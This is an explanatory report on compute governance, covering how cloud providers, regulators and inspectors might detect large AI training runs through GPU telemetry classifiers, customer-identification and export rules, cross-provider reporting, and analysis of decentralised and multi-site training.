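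Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep its chips steadily busy, exchange data between servers in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Chips running inference for users tend to have more variable activity. Reinforcement learning probably makes this distinction less reliable, because it includes so much inference.

Number formats are another weak clue. Heim and colleagues suggest that the low-precision formats common in AI could help distinguish AI workloads from most scientific computing. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that number formats can distinguish training from inference, and point out that the AI company Inflection had trained a large model with 8-bit numbers by 2023. Changes in the memory that holds the model's parameters might be a better signal of training, because they would be difficult for a customer to hide. Providers could not monitor these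 changes in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart thought that ability might take up to three years to develop.

### The MIT Supercloud experiments

Heim and colleagues' best evidence for the second stage came from an academic computing cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released records of 3,430 jobs from a cluster with 448 V100s, Nvidia chips two generations older than the H100. They had run the jobs themselves, training well-known neural networks for images, text and graphs, and labelled each job with its network. They challenged other researchers to identify the network from the chip's readings.

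Each example was one minute of readings from one chip, about 540 from each of seven sensors, including power, temperature and memory use. The team reduced them to 28 numbers describing how much each reading varied and which readings rose and fell together. They then used a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to identify which of 26 networks the job used. It was right 93% of the time for minutes from the middle of a job. For the first minute, the best of the team's classifiers was right 83% of the time, perhaps because different jobs load and prepare their data in similar ways.

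Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, improved on this by using readings from the whole job. They divided each job's readings into 100 or 1,000 windows and gave the classifier the average or the spread in each window. Accuracy rose above 95%, though that figure may be somewhat inflated. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 series of readings, and the researchers appear to have split these series at random between training and testing. The classifier could therefore have been trained on one chip's readings and tested on nearly identical readings from another chip in the same job.

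Neither experiment tested whether a classifier could tell training from inference, because all the labelled jobs were training jobs. The jobs were also tiny by current standards. At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster would need more than a century to perform 10^26 FLOP.

Above all, the researchers weren't trying to hide anything: they chose standard networks, ran them normally and labelled them correctly. A tenant who wanted to conceal a training run could write unusual software, change how steadily the chips work or mix training with other jobs, and a classifier trained only on cooperative users' jobs might not recognise the disguised run. Heim and colleagues expect such disguises to waste computation, perhaps enough to make them too expensive in a run costing tens of millions of dollars, but they had no measurements of the waste.

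A classifier with a 5% error rate may be too inaccurate if each alarm goes to a regulator. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are reportable training runs, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of each kind. It will catch nine or ten of the runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs, so five out of six alarms will be false. Staff could investigate the 60 or so flagged jobs before reporting any, but they would need to ask customers for information the provider doesn't have.

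*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed workload classification that protects privacy and withstands evasion as unsolved. More recent experiments address parts of the problem. Rahman and Tajdari tested a chip-telemetry classifier against operators who disguise their training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single chip from outside, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw of a whole data centre. None of the three studies used records from a commercial cloud provider with real customers. Ansari writes that classification becomes less accurate when a customer spreads training over several providers.

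### Customer identification in US law

In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have given cloud providers a formal part in detecting training runs. The rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*, they would also have been responsible for foreign resellers of their services. They would have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks.

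The proposal's identity checks came from an executive order President Trump issued in January 2021, and its reports on AI training came from President Biden's Order 14110. Neither requirement covered American developers, who would have reported their own runs separately under Order 14110. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend customer identification to domestic developers so that the government could compare the provider's records with the developer's report.

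Cloud companies objected to the breadth of the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposal defined cloud services without a coherent scope and gave providers too little guidance on how to identify customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) acknowledged the security concerns behind the proposal.

The rule seems never to have become final. The last step recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* is the end of the comment period on 29 April 2024. When AGORA, a database of AI laws, collected the text in March 2025, its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal. By then Trump had revoked Order 14110, which had been the basis for the reports on training.

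Customer checks returned in November 2026, this time through export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The new rule requires a supplier to get a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked sites.

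That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, that many chips could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. Under the rule, companies must therefore ask about customers far too small to be suspected of training a 10^26 FLOP model.

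Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted companies and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A restricted company could still rent through an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that operators may have to identify their customers' customers, which their existing contracts may not entitle them to do.

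These checks concern who gets the computing power and how much. The rule also covers customers that train models for restricted companies, but it does not appear to require anyone to report training compute. The rule's main restrictions do not apply to an American developer renting chips for its own model.

### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Customers may object to these schemes on privacy grounds, partly because they fear that a government will use records collected for AI safety to spy on them or help their competitors. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and American orders in 2022 for Microsoft to give access to more than 42,000 accounts. The EU's Court of Justice has also struck down two arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. Customers who distrust a provider's government could move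 to a country with fewer checks, taking their training runs out of view.

Heim and colleagues reply that a scheme for frontier AI needs to cover only a few large companies. European privacy law mainly protects individuals, so records of a company's chip use raise fewer legal problems. Providers already collect most of the data and could keep it to themselves unless they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, a provider could report to the customer's own government instead of the US government.

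This answer works well for a scheme limited to very large customers, but not for the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer of an American cloud company. A scheme is also harder to keep narrow if a developer can divide a run among many accounts. Scher and Thiergart recommend assuming that a provider's apparently separate customers could all be working for one actor. To test this, a provider would have to check customers much smaller than a frontier developer.

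Usage records can also reveal trade secrets. Heim and colleagues note that even readings that contain no customer data could expose some details of that data. A provider that knows how many chips a customer uses, how those chips communicate and when activity changes might infer when a new model is coming or how the customer trains it. This is especially sensitive when the provider competes with the customer, as SpaceXAI and Google do with Anthropic.

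Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove facts about a run, such as its total compute, without revealing the model or the training text. The customer runs its software inside a protected part of the chip, which produces a signed statement that the provider or a regulator can check. The H100 supports confidential computing, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated it for this purpose in commercial data centres. The verifier would also have to trust the chip's security.

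### Developers that own their data centres

All of this depends on the provider having some independence from the developer. When Google trains a model on its own chips, the cloud provider and the developer are the same company, so the usage records are another form of self-reporting. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to a company's internal use, so that it cannot avoid them by saying it has no customer. That would require the company to keep the records but not give anyone else a reason to check them.

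When a developer rents computing power, both the developer and the cloud provider keep records. If the developer understates its use, its figure should not match the provider's invoice or the payments in both companies' accounts. The two companies could agree to lie, and Heim and colleagues worry about this when a provider has invested in its customer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. But they would need cooperation from staff at both companies, while a developer that owns its chips could falsify the figures alone.

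For such companies, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and a register of chip sales. They also raise the possibility of licensing providers and limiting the partnerships that give providers the most reason to collude. A register and an inspection could show how many chips a company had, but not how much of the chips' time went to training rather than other work.

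## Runs split across providers or sites

A cloud provider's records cover only the work a customer does with that provider, but a training run can use several providers. Dividing a run among accounts or providers to conceal it, so that no part reaches a reporting threshold, is called structuring. Companies also split runs across distant sites, but they do this openly because power is scarce in any one place. In both cases, an observer has to work out that separate workloads belong to the same run.

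The word "structuring" comes from finance, where it means breaking a large payment into amounts too small for a bank to report. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) expected AI developers to try the same thing with compute and suggested that providers share information to find customers who buy from several of them.

### How providers could detect structuring

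Heim and colleagues think a run spread over one provider's own data centres is fairly easy to notice, but a run split across several providers is much harder. They argue that an operator would need more than ten providers to stay under a threshold, and would struggle to find that many with enough chips. The number needed depends on the size of the run. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP would need more than 25 providers, but a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would need only two. Splitting a run to stay under the threshold is therefore most practical when the run is only slightly above it.

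*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) makes the most detailed case for detection. It covers three scenarios. In a sequential split, the operator trains with one provider, then takes the partly trained parameters to the next. In a parallel split, machines at several providers train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates. In the third scenario, the operator disguises training as another workload, such as answering users or simulating the weather.

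Seferis and Fist's scheme assumes that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, that these providers know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They count the scheme as a success if evading it stretches the run to three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then.

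Each provider asks the customer what a job is for. Unless the answer is training, the provider compares three figures with fixed limits: the operations the rented chips could perform in total, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. It labels a job above all three limits as training, and a job above one or two as potentially training.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first limit at 10^24 FLOP, so that providers notice the parts of a split run. An operator would have to split a 10^26 FLOP run into more than 100 parts to keep each one below that limit. The limit on speed should be low enough that a frontier run kept below it would take three or four years. For 10^26 FLOP in three years, that is about 10^18 FLOP per second, or 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation with 16-bit precision.

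Someone who has all the reports then adds up each customer's flagged jobs. They count jobs together if the jobs follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. If a customer trains for 4 × 10^25 FLOP with each of three providers in turn, each provider sees a large job that is legal on its own, and only the combined reports show the total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

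Providers would therefore have to share the dates, size and speed of each job, how much data it exchanged with other clusters, and a customer identifier. They could leave out code, training data and the customer's legal name. But each customer needs the same identifier at every provider, so someone must first establish which accounts belong to the same company.

Seferis and Fist argue that an operator cannot evade the limits by masking a training job, because the operator can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations the job needs. Dividing a job in time doesn't change its total number of operations, and parallel jobs can be detected through the data they exchange. Their reasoning is sound for large jobs, but they did not test the scheme on any provider's records.

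### Recognising training on each provider's machines

Rahman and Tajdari point out that the argument depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own chips. If customers can disguise training, they write, the defence against structuring fails. Seferis and Fist think a rough classification is enough, since a provider can flag every doubtful job for inspectors to check.

The limits would catch disguised training, but also a great deal of legitimate work. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 GPU-hours, which cost $1–2 million at the rental prices used earlier. Many companies spend that much. A company that only answered users' questions could eventually pass 10^26 operations in total, and the scheme would flag it for inspection too. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, but a limit of 10^24 would flag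 far more companies than those few. Unless providers learn to tell training from inference reliably, inspectors will have to examine most large customers.

### Providers in different countries

Suppose a customer does half of a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP training run in the United States and half in a country that shares no records. The American regulator would see only 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under its threshold. It could still inspect the American half, which is far above 10^24 FLOP, and ask where the parameters came from or went next, but it could not make the foreign provider confirm the answer.

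Seferis and Fist recognise that coordination between the United States, the European Union and China is the main obstacle. They propose an international body, or a voluntary exchange among providers until such a body exists. A voluntary exchange would be least useful for detecting operators with something to hide, because they could choose a provider that had not joined.

A similar problem arises if a customer rents from each provider through a different front company, because nobody knows which jobs to add together. In a parallel split, traffic between the clusters could still link the companies, but in a sequential split the only link is the copied parameter file. Seferis and Fist discuss sequential splits only briefly, because the jobs add up to the same total whether or not the customer divides the work. Without a reliable way to identify the customer, though, a sequential split may be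 the hardest kind to detect.

### What the sites have to exchange

In a parallel run, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text. The copies will diverge into different models unless the sites combine their corrections, as the chips in one cluster do in every iteration.

A full set of corrections for a model with a trillion parameters contains a trillion numbers. At two bytes each, that is 2 TB, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second (Gb/s). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 updates. That is about one every 20 seconds over its 54 days of pre-training. If the chips had to wait 160 seconds after every update, they would be idle almost 90% of the time, and the exchanges alone would take more than 14 months.

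Google researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many iterations without contacting the others. The sites then average their total changes to the parameters, and all continue from the result. The researchers found that exchanging updates only once every 500 iterations reduced performance slightly. At that rate, 235,000 iterations need 470 exchanges, which take about 21 hours in total on the same connection.

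Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only the largest one in 64 of its changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Participants kept a record of what they left out and added most of it to later exchanges. For a trillion parameters, this would reduce an exchange from 2 TB to about 27 GB.

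| Connection | Full exchange (2 TB) | Compressed exchange (27 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mb/s, ordinary broadband | 44 hours | 36 minutes |
| 100 Gb/s | 160 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 111.2 Tb/s, dedicated fibre | 0.14 seconds | 2 milliseconds |

These savings weaken one of Seferis and Fist's arguments. They expected the remaining traffic to be very large and easy to detect even if operators cut communication a thousandfold. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates every 30 iterations. With that interval and the same compression, a site training the trillion-parameter model would send about 214 TB over the whole run. Over 90 days, this averages 220 Mb/s, less than the average American household's download speed.

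A cloud provider could still notice the traffic, because it knows which customer's cluster is sending it and where it goes. Seferis and Fist would treat any training cluster as suspicious if it exchanges data with the outside. But clusters that serve models to users do this routinely, so the provider again has to know which clusters are training.

Seferis and Fist also expect the exchanges to come at regular intervals. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet in 2024, exchanged updates about once every 38 minutes, but Kryś and colleagues point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that an operator could vary the interval. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, describes a method that lets groups of chips train independently and combines their updates once enough groups have reported. Seferis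 and Fist concede that their argument does not hold for training with almost no exchange, for instance if a developer trained the experts in a mixture-of-experts model separately and joined them at the end. Nobody has shown that this works at frontier scale.

### Multi-site training in the open

A company that can lay its own fibre doesn't need to reduce communication so much. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. About 4,800 km of fibre would connect them. Epoch calculates that the sites could exchange updates for a model of 72 trillion parameters in less than a quarter of a second. These exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

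Companies have already split training across sites on a smaller scale. According to Epoch, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google introduced a network called Virgo in 2026 for workloads too large for one data centre, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for the same purpose. The infrastructure company WhiteFiber (2026) announced in July that it had connected two data centres 83 km apart at 111.2 terabits a second. The figures are the company's own and come from an initial test.

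When a run can be split across sites, an observer can no longer bound its size from one site's power and chips, and has to add up every site that could be working together. The sites in Epoch's example would be hard to miss, at 300–800 MW each. New fibre is also visible, because crews have to dig along thousands of kilometres of road and companies need permits in several states. But WhiteFiber used dark fibre, which is unused cable already in the ground, so there was no construction to observe.

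### The largest decentralised runs

Several groups train models over the ordinary internet, partly so that people without a large data centre can contribute.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Grok 4's estimated compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 8,300 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 |
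| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 16,000 |

In May 2026, Covenant-72B was the largest published run that used DiLoCo or a method derived from it. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a much smaller run that finished in June. Covenant-72B used about half the compute at which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training, and a twentieth of the European threshold.

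About 20 participants trained Covenant-72B, each using eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to *ImportAI 449*. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as many tokens in an ordinary data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored lower, at 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differed in their training data and methods. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so better data for Covenant-72B may have hidden some of the performance lost by training over the internet.

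More tightly controlled experiments do show a loss of efficiency. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one copy of the model to eight reduced performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5 would. Extrapolating to 10,000 copies, Epoch estimates that a decentralised run would need six times as much compute as a central one to reach the same performance.

Epoch found that the compute of decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but did not expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade. Covenant-72B used only eight times as much compute as the 2024 run INTELLECT-1, so growth may already have slowed. These projects were public, and Covenant-72B's participants put their updates in online storage that all of them could read. The runs are good evidence that training over the internet works, but not that anyone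 could do it secretly.

### Does distributed training undermine compute thresholds?

Ansari cites a sceptic, Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governments could regulate it only by controlling all such computing. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position and warns that frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

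In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates what evasion would cost. The simulated operator keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the treaty proposal's limit for unregistered clusters. The sites communicate over 100 Mb/s internet connections and have up to two years to finish the training run.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations the chips perform | Compute for an equally good model at one site |
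|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The fourth column follows from Rahman's efficiency figures. Splitting a run wastes some operations because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Small sites also can't hold a large model, so the operator has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. In the last row, the chips perform about twelve times as many operations as a single site would need to train a model of the same quality.

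Rahman concludes that distributed training can pass every existing or proposed threshold. However, his efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters, and he extrapolates to up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B supported his predictions for a larger model, but with only about 20 participants. The two-year limit also assumes that a treaty has slowed progress in AI. Under current conditions, he estimates that a run longer than about four and a half months would be outperformed by one that started later with better chips and methods.

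In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centre compute for frontier models, even when each company's sites are counted together. Governments could therefore track the chips those companies buy, wherever they end up, and cloud providers could share records of their largest customers.

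For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Rahman's own figures support Heim and Pilz. The 4,706 sites would contain about 75,000 H100s, cost $3.8 billion and produce a worse model. A single site could do the same run in two years with 2,000–4,000 H100s, depending on the number format, for $100–200 million at Rahman's prices. Few organisations could pay for the 4,706 sites, and those that could would have trouble buying that many chips unnoticed. At 10^24 FLOP, Rahman is right, because two clusters small enough to go unregistered could do the run, and thousands of companies could afford them. The European threshold of 10^25 lies in between. For now, a developer that wanted to evade it would have little reason to split a run, because the law relies on the developer's own count.

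### The traces that remain

Distributing a run makes each site harder to see but requires more chips, sites and people. Rahman therefore recommends a compulsory chip register like the one described earlier, though chips already in use may be unable to report their location. Whistleblower programmes would also become more useful, because technicians would have to install and repair equipment in hundreds of places. An inspector who found one site might learn of others. Rahman expects these methods to work less well against a state than against a company.

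Rahman has little hope for monitoring internet traffic, because most of it is encrypted and the volumes are ordinary. But he considers someone looking for unknown sites among millions of broadband connections, while Seferis and Fist rely on a cloud provider that can see which customer's cluster is sending the data, so their views conflict less than they seem to.

Inspectors could restrict the connections themselves, but only at sites they know about. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group producing 100,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, would send only 3.2 Mb/s, while even the compressed updates for a trillion-parameter model average 220 Mb/s. A limit between those figures would let the group answer users but not take part efficiently in pre-training such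 a model.

Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict in this way. One site can update the model while others generate the attempts and send back only text. When the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 with this setup, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. A provider that classified the work at a generating site as inference would be correct, even though the work was part of a training run. The best clue might be the incoming data, because the site needs a new copy of the parameters every few updates, probably much more often than a company would replace a model that serves the public.

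## An experiment with the counters built into GPUs

Detecting a split run first requires recognising training on the individual chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed storing the evidence on the chips. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip's work, copy the model parameters in its memory to the owner's storage, and keep a hash, a short code that matches only that exact copy. An inspector could later read the hash and ask the owner for the matching copy, along with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspector would then check that training on this data would have produced those parameters. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the scheme needs a test that takes less.

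Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips. The chance of finding at least one record of a given run is

1 − (1 − share of chips used × chance that a chip holds a record)^(number of inspections).

In one of Shavit's examples, an owner with 100,000 H100s uses 314 of them at full speed for a year to perform about 10^25 FLOP. Each chip saves a record every ten days on average, so it has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past 30 days. An inspector who examined 771 chips over the year would have a 90% chance of finding the run. A run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP uses more chips, so 60 inspections would be enough. Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors could check ten million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 FLOP, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the legal limit, because a record made before a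 run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation.

The scheme has a gap at the first step, because companies also use these chips for work such as climate modelling and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to detect whether a job was training a neural network. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would not cover them.

### Nine readings, once a second

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether workload classification works against deliberate evasion. Two months later Rahman and Tajdari published such a test, which they presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. They used readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide for routine management. These readings contain no model parameters or training data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the GPU.

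Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings once a second on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, with up to eight GPUs in one server. The readings were how busy the processor was, how busy the memory was, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data flowing in and out over the connection to the rest of the server.

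| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image and language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training made to look like inference or unrelated work |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing, idle GPUs |

The 1,404 runs took 117 GPU-hours in total, an average of five minutes each.

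One second of readings contains little information, so the researchers divided each run into overlapping 30-second windows. For each window they calculated 166 numbers, such as the average power, how much it varied, whether it rose and fell regularly, and how fast memory use was growing. They gave these numbers to a random forest, the kind of classifier used in the MIT Supercloud experiments. Each decision tree in the forest applies yes-or-no tests to a window, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount, until it reaches a label. Software builds the 400 trees from labelled examples, with some randomness in each so that they make different mistakes. The forest combines their results into a probability that the GPU is training.

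The patterns over time matter because inference can use a chip in much the same way as training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference set-ups on an H100. In 101 of them, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory was within the range for training.

### Accuracy on ordinary and disguised work

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate). The researchers kept all the windows from a run together, so they never trained the classifier on one part of a run and tested it on another. This avoids the problem that may have inflated the Supercloud results.

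These figures come from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include nearly all the disguised ones, although the paper introduces them as a baseline without disguises. They also include repeated runs of the same programs. When Rahman and Tajdari left each ordinary program out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on it, the average accuracy was 97.6%. Leaving out a GPU model made less difference. A classifier trained on any eight of the nine models was right at least 99.4% of the time on the ninth. Many programs had run on several models, though, so this is better evidence that the method works on new chips than on new software.

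The researchers then ran five rounds. In each, they designed new disguises, tested the existing classifier on them, and trained a new classifier with those disguises among its examples. The last column of the table shows how well a classifier recognised a disguise when it had been trained on other disguises but not that one.

| Round | Class of disguise | Recognised by the previous classifier | Recognised after learning from other disguises |
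|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the GPU works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other software | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations of these on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the disguise over several GPUs | 71–100% | about 100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with access to the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

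Once a disguise was among the training examples, the new classifier recognised it every time. A regulator could therefore respond to any disguise, but only after discovering it.

Mean accuracy was 95.2% for disguises left out of the examples, or 92.2% with the fifth round included. Rahman and Tajdari grouped the disguises into 20 families, and five of these had detection rates below 90%. Two of the five came from the final round, where the evader could study the classifier, and the harder of the two had a detection rate of 43%. The evader had no such access for the other three, which had rates of 59%, 80% and 87%.

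The mean gives every family equal weight, but an operator hiding a run would choose the disguise most likely to work. If the operator could first test its disguises on a similar classifier, the 59% is more relevant than the 95%. Rahman and Tajdari report no false-positive rates with these detection rates, so it is unclear how many legitimate jobs the classifiers would have flagged.

They expect disguises to be too expensive for a frontier run. Training a model on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much computation as running it on them, and an operator can't train the model without doing that work. But the nine readings don't show how many tokens the GPU processed. A monitor sees only the total energy, which an operator could attribute to inference on more tokens.

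The cost of a disguise also depends on what else the chips do. If training gets only a tenth of each chip's time, finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days takes about 325,000 H100s instead of 32,500. Buying the extra chips just for the disguise would be ruinous, but an operator that already used them to serve paying customers would lose much less. Rahman and Tajdari did not measure how much the disguises slow training. For the white-box disguises of the fifth round, they leave that question to future work.

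Rahman and Tajdari got their best results on disguises that ran on several GPUs at once, which is closer to how developers train large models. The classifier recognised at least 99.6% of these disguises, even when it had not seen them before. The researchers credit the traffic between the GPUs. None of the nine readings measures the fast links that carry this traffic, so the classifier presumably picked up its effects on power and processor use. The experiment included only four families of these disguises, and none used more than eight GPUs, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The researchers expect large runs to remain distinctive because they involve so much communication between GPUs, but they have not tested this.

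The experiment also did not include inference for many users at once, which is how a commercial chatbot runs, and its categories of ordinary training did not include reinforcement learning. These two workloads are probably the hardest to tell apart, since reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. The disguises all used standard AI software, so the results may not hold for an operator that writes its own low-level code for the chip. The researchers did not test chips from Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei.

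### Why three flags in four could be false

A false-positive rate of 3.06% is low enough for the classifier's flags to be reliable when training is common. Training accounted for more than half of the windows in the experiment, and 97.4% of the windows that the classifier flagged were training. In a data centre that mostly serves users, the same error rates would make most of the flags false alarms.

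Suppose a verifier makes 10,000 observations, each a single window from a different chip, and 1% of the chips are training.

| | Observations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Other work | 9,900 | 303 | 9,597 |
| Total | 10,000 | 402 | 9,598 |

The classifier catches almost all the training, but only 99 of its 402 flags are correct, so about three in four are false. In the earlier cloud example, with 5% error rates, five in six were false. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 1% for half of the flags to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct.

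The classifier gives a probability that a workload is training, and the verifier chooses the threshold for flagging it. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer customers but misses more training. A cloud provider would probably prefer a higher threshold, while an inspector looking for a secret run might accept more false alarms.

Watching for longer helps if the errors are random. A chip produces 2,880 separate windows a day, so one that never trains would be wrongly flagged about 88 times a day, and nobody would act on a single flag. The verifier could instead take ten windows from each chip and flag the chip only if at least six look like training. If the errors were independent, the chance of flagging a chip that never trains would fall to about one in 6.45 million.

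But the errors may come from particular programs that always resemble training. If so, observing ten windows would falsely flag the same 3.06% of honest jobs as observing one.

| Method | Training chips flagged, of 100 | Other chips flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One window from each chip | 99 | 303 |
| Ten windows, independent errors | 100 | 0 |
| Ten windows, with the same jobs wrong every time | 99 | 303 |

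The real result would lie somewhere between the last two rows. Rahman and Tajdari report their errors by window rather than by run, so their figures don't show where. Looking at more chips has the same limit, since a customer running an unusual simulation on 1,000 GPUs could cause false alarms on all 1,000 at once.

Repetition could also expose some disguised training. If a classifier flags a disguised job in 43% of its windows, that job will stand out among honest jobs that average 3%. It will stand out less if some honest jobs are also flagged 43% of the time. An operator with access to the classifier could also change the disguise until the rate fell. Correcting persistent errors requires different evidence, such as an explanation from the customer or a second type of measurement. Billing records can limit the search to customers with enough chips for a large run, among whom training is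 probably much more common than 1%.

Even a correct flag doesn't show how much computation a run has used. The online post *flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes a small attempt, on a machine with two V100s, to estimate the number of operations directly from GPU readings.

### Who controls the readings

Rahman and Tajdari assume the readings are genuine. This is reasonable for a cloud provider watching a customer, as long as the provider controls the server's operating system and the customer controls only its own programs. The provider can then read the counters without the customer's help.

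A company that owns its chips controls all the software on them, so it could send an inspector false readings or replay genuine ones from an earlier inference job. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their results depend on in this case. The monitor must read the counters through a path that the owner can't alter. The chip must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware, in a way that prevents anyone from reusing old ones. The verifier must be able to confirm that nobody has replaced the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

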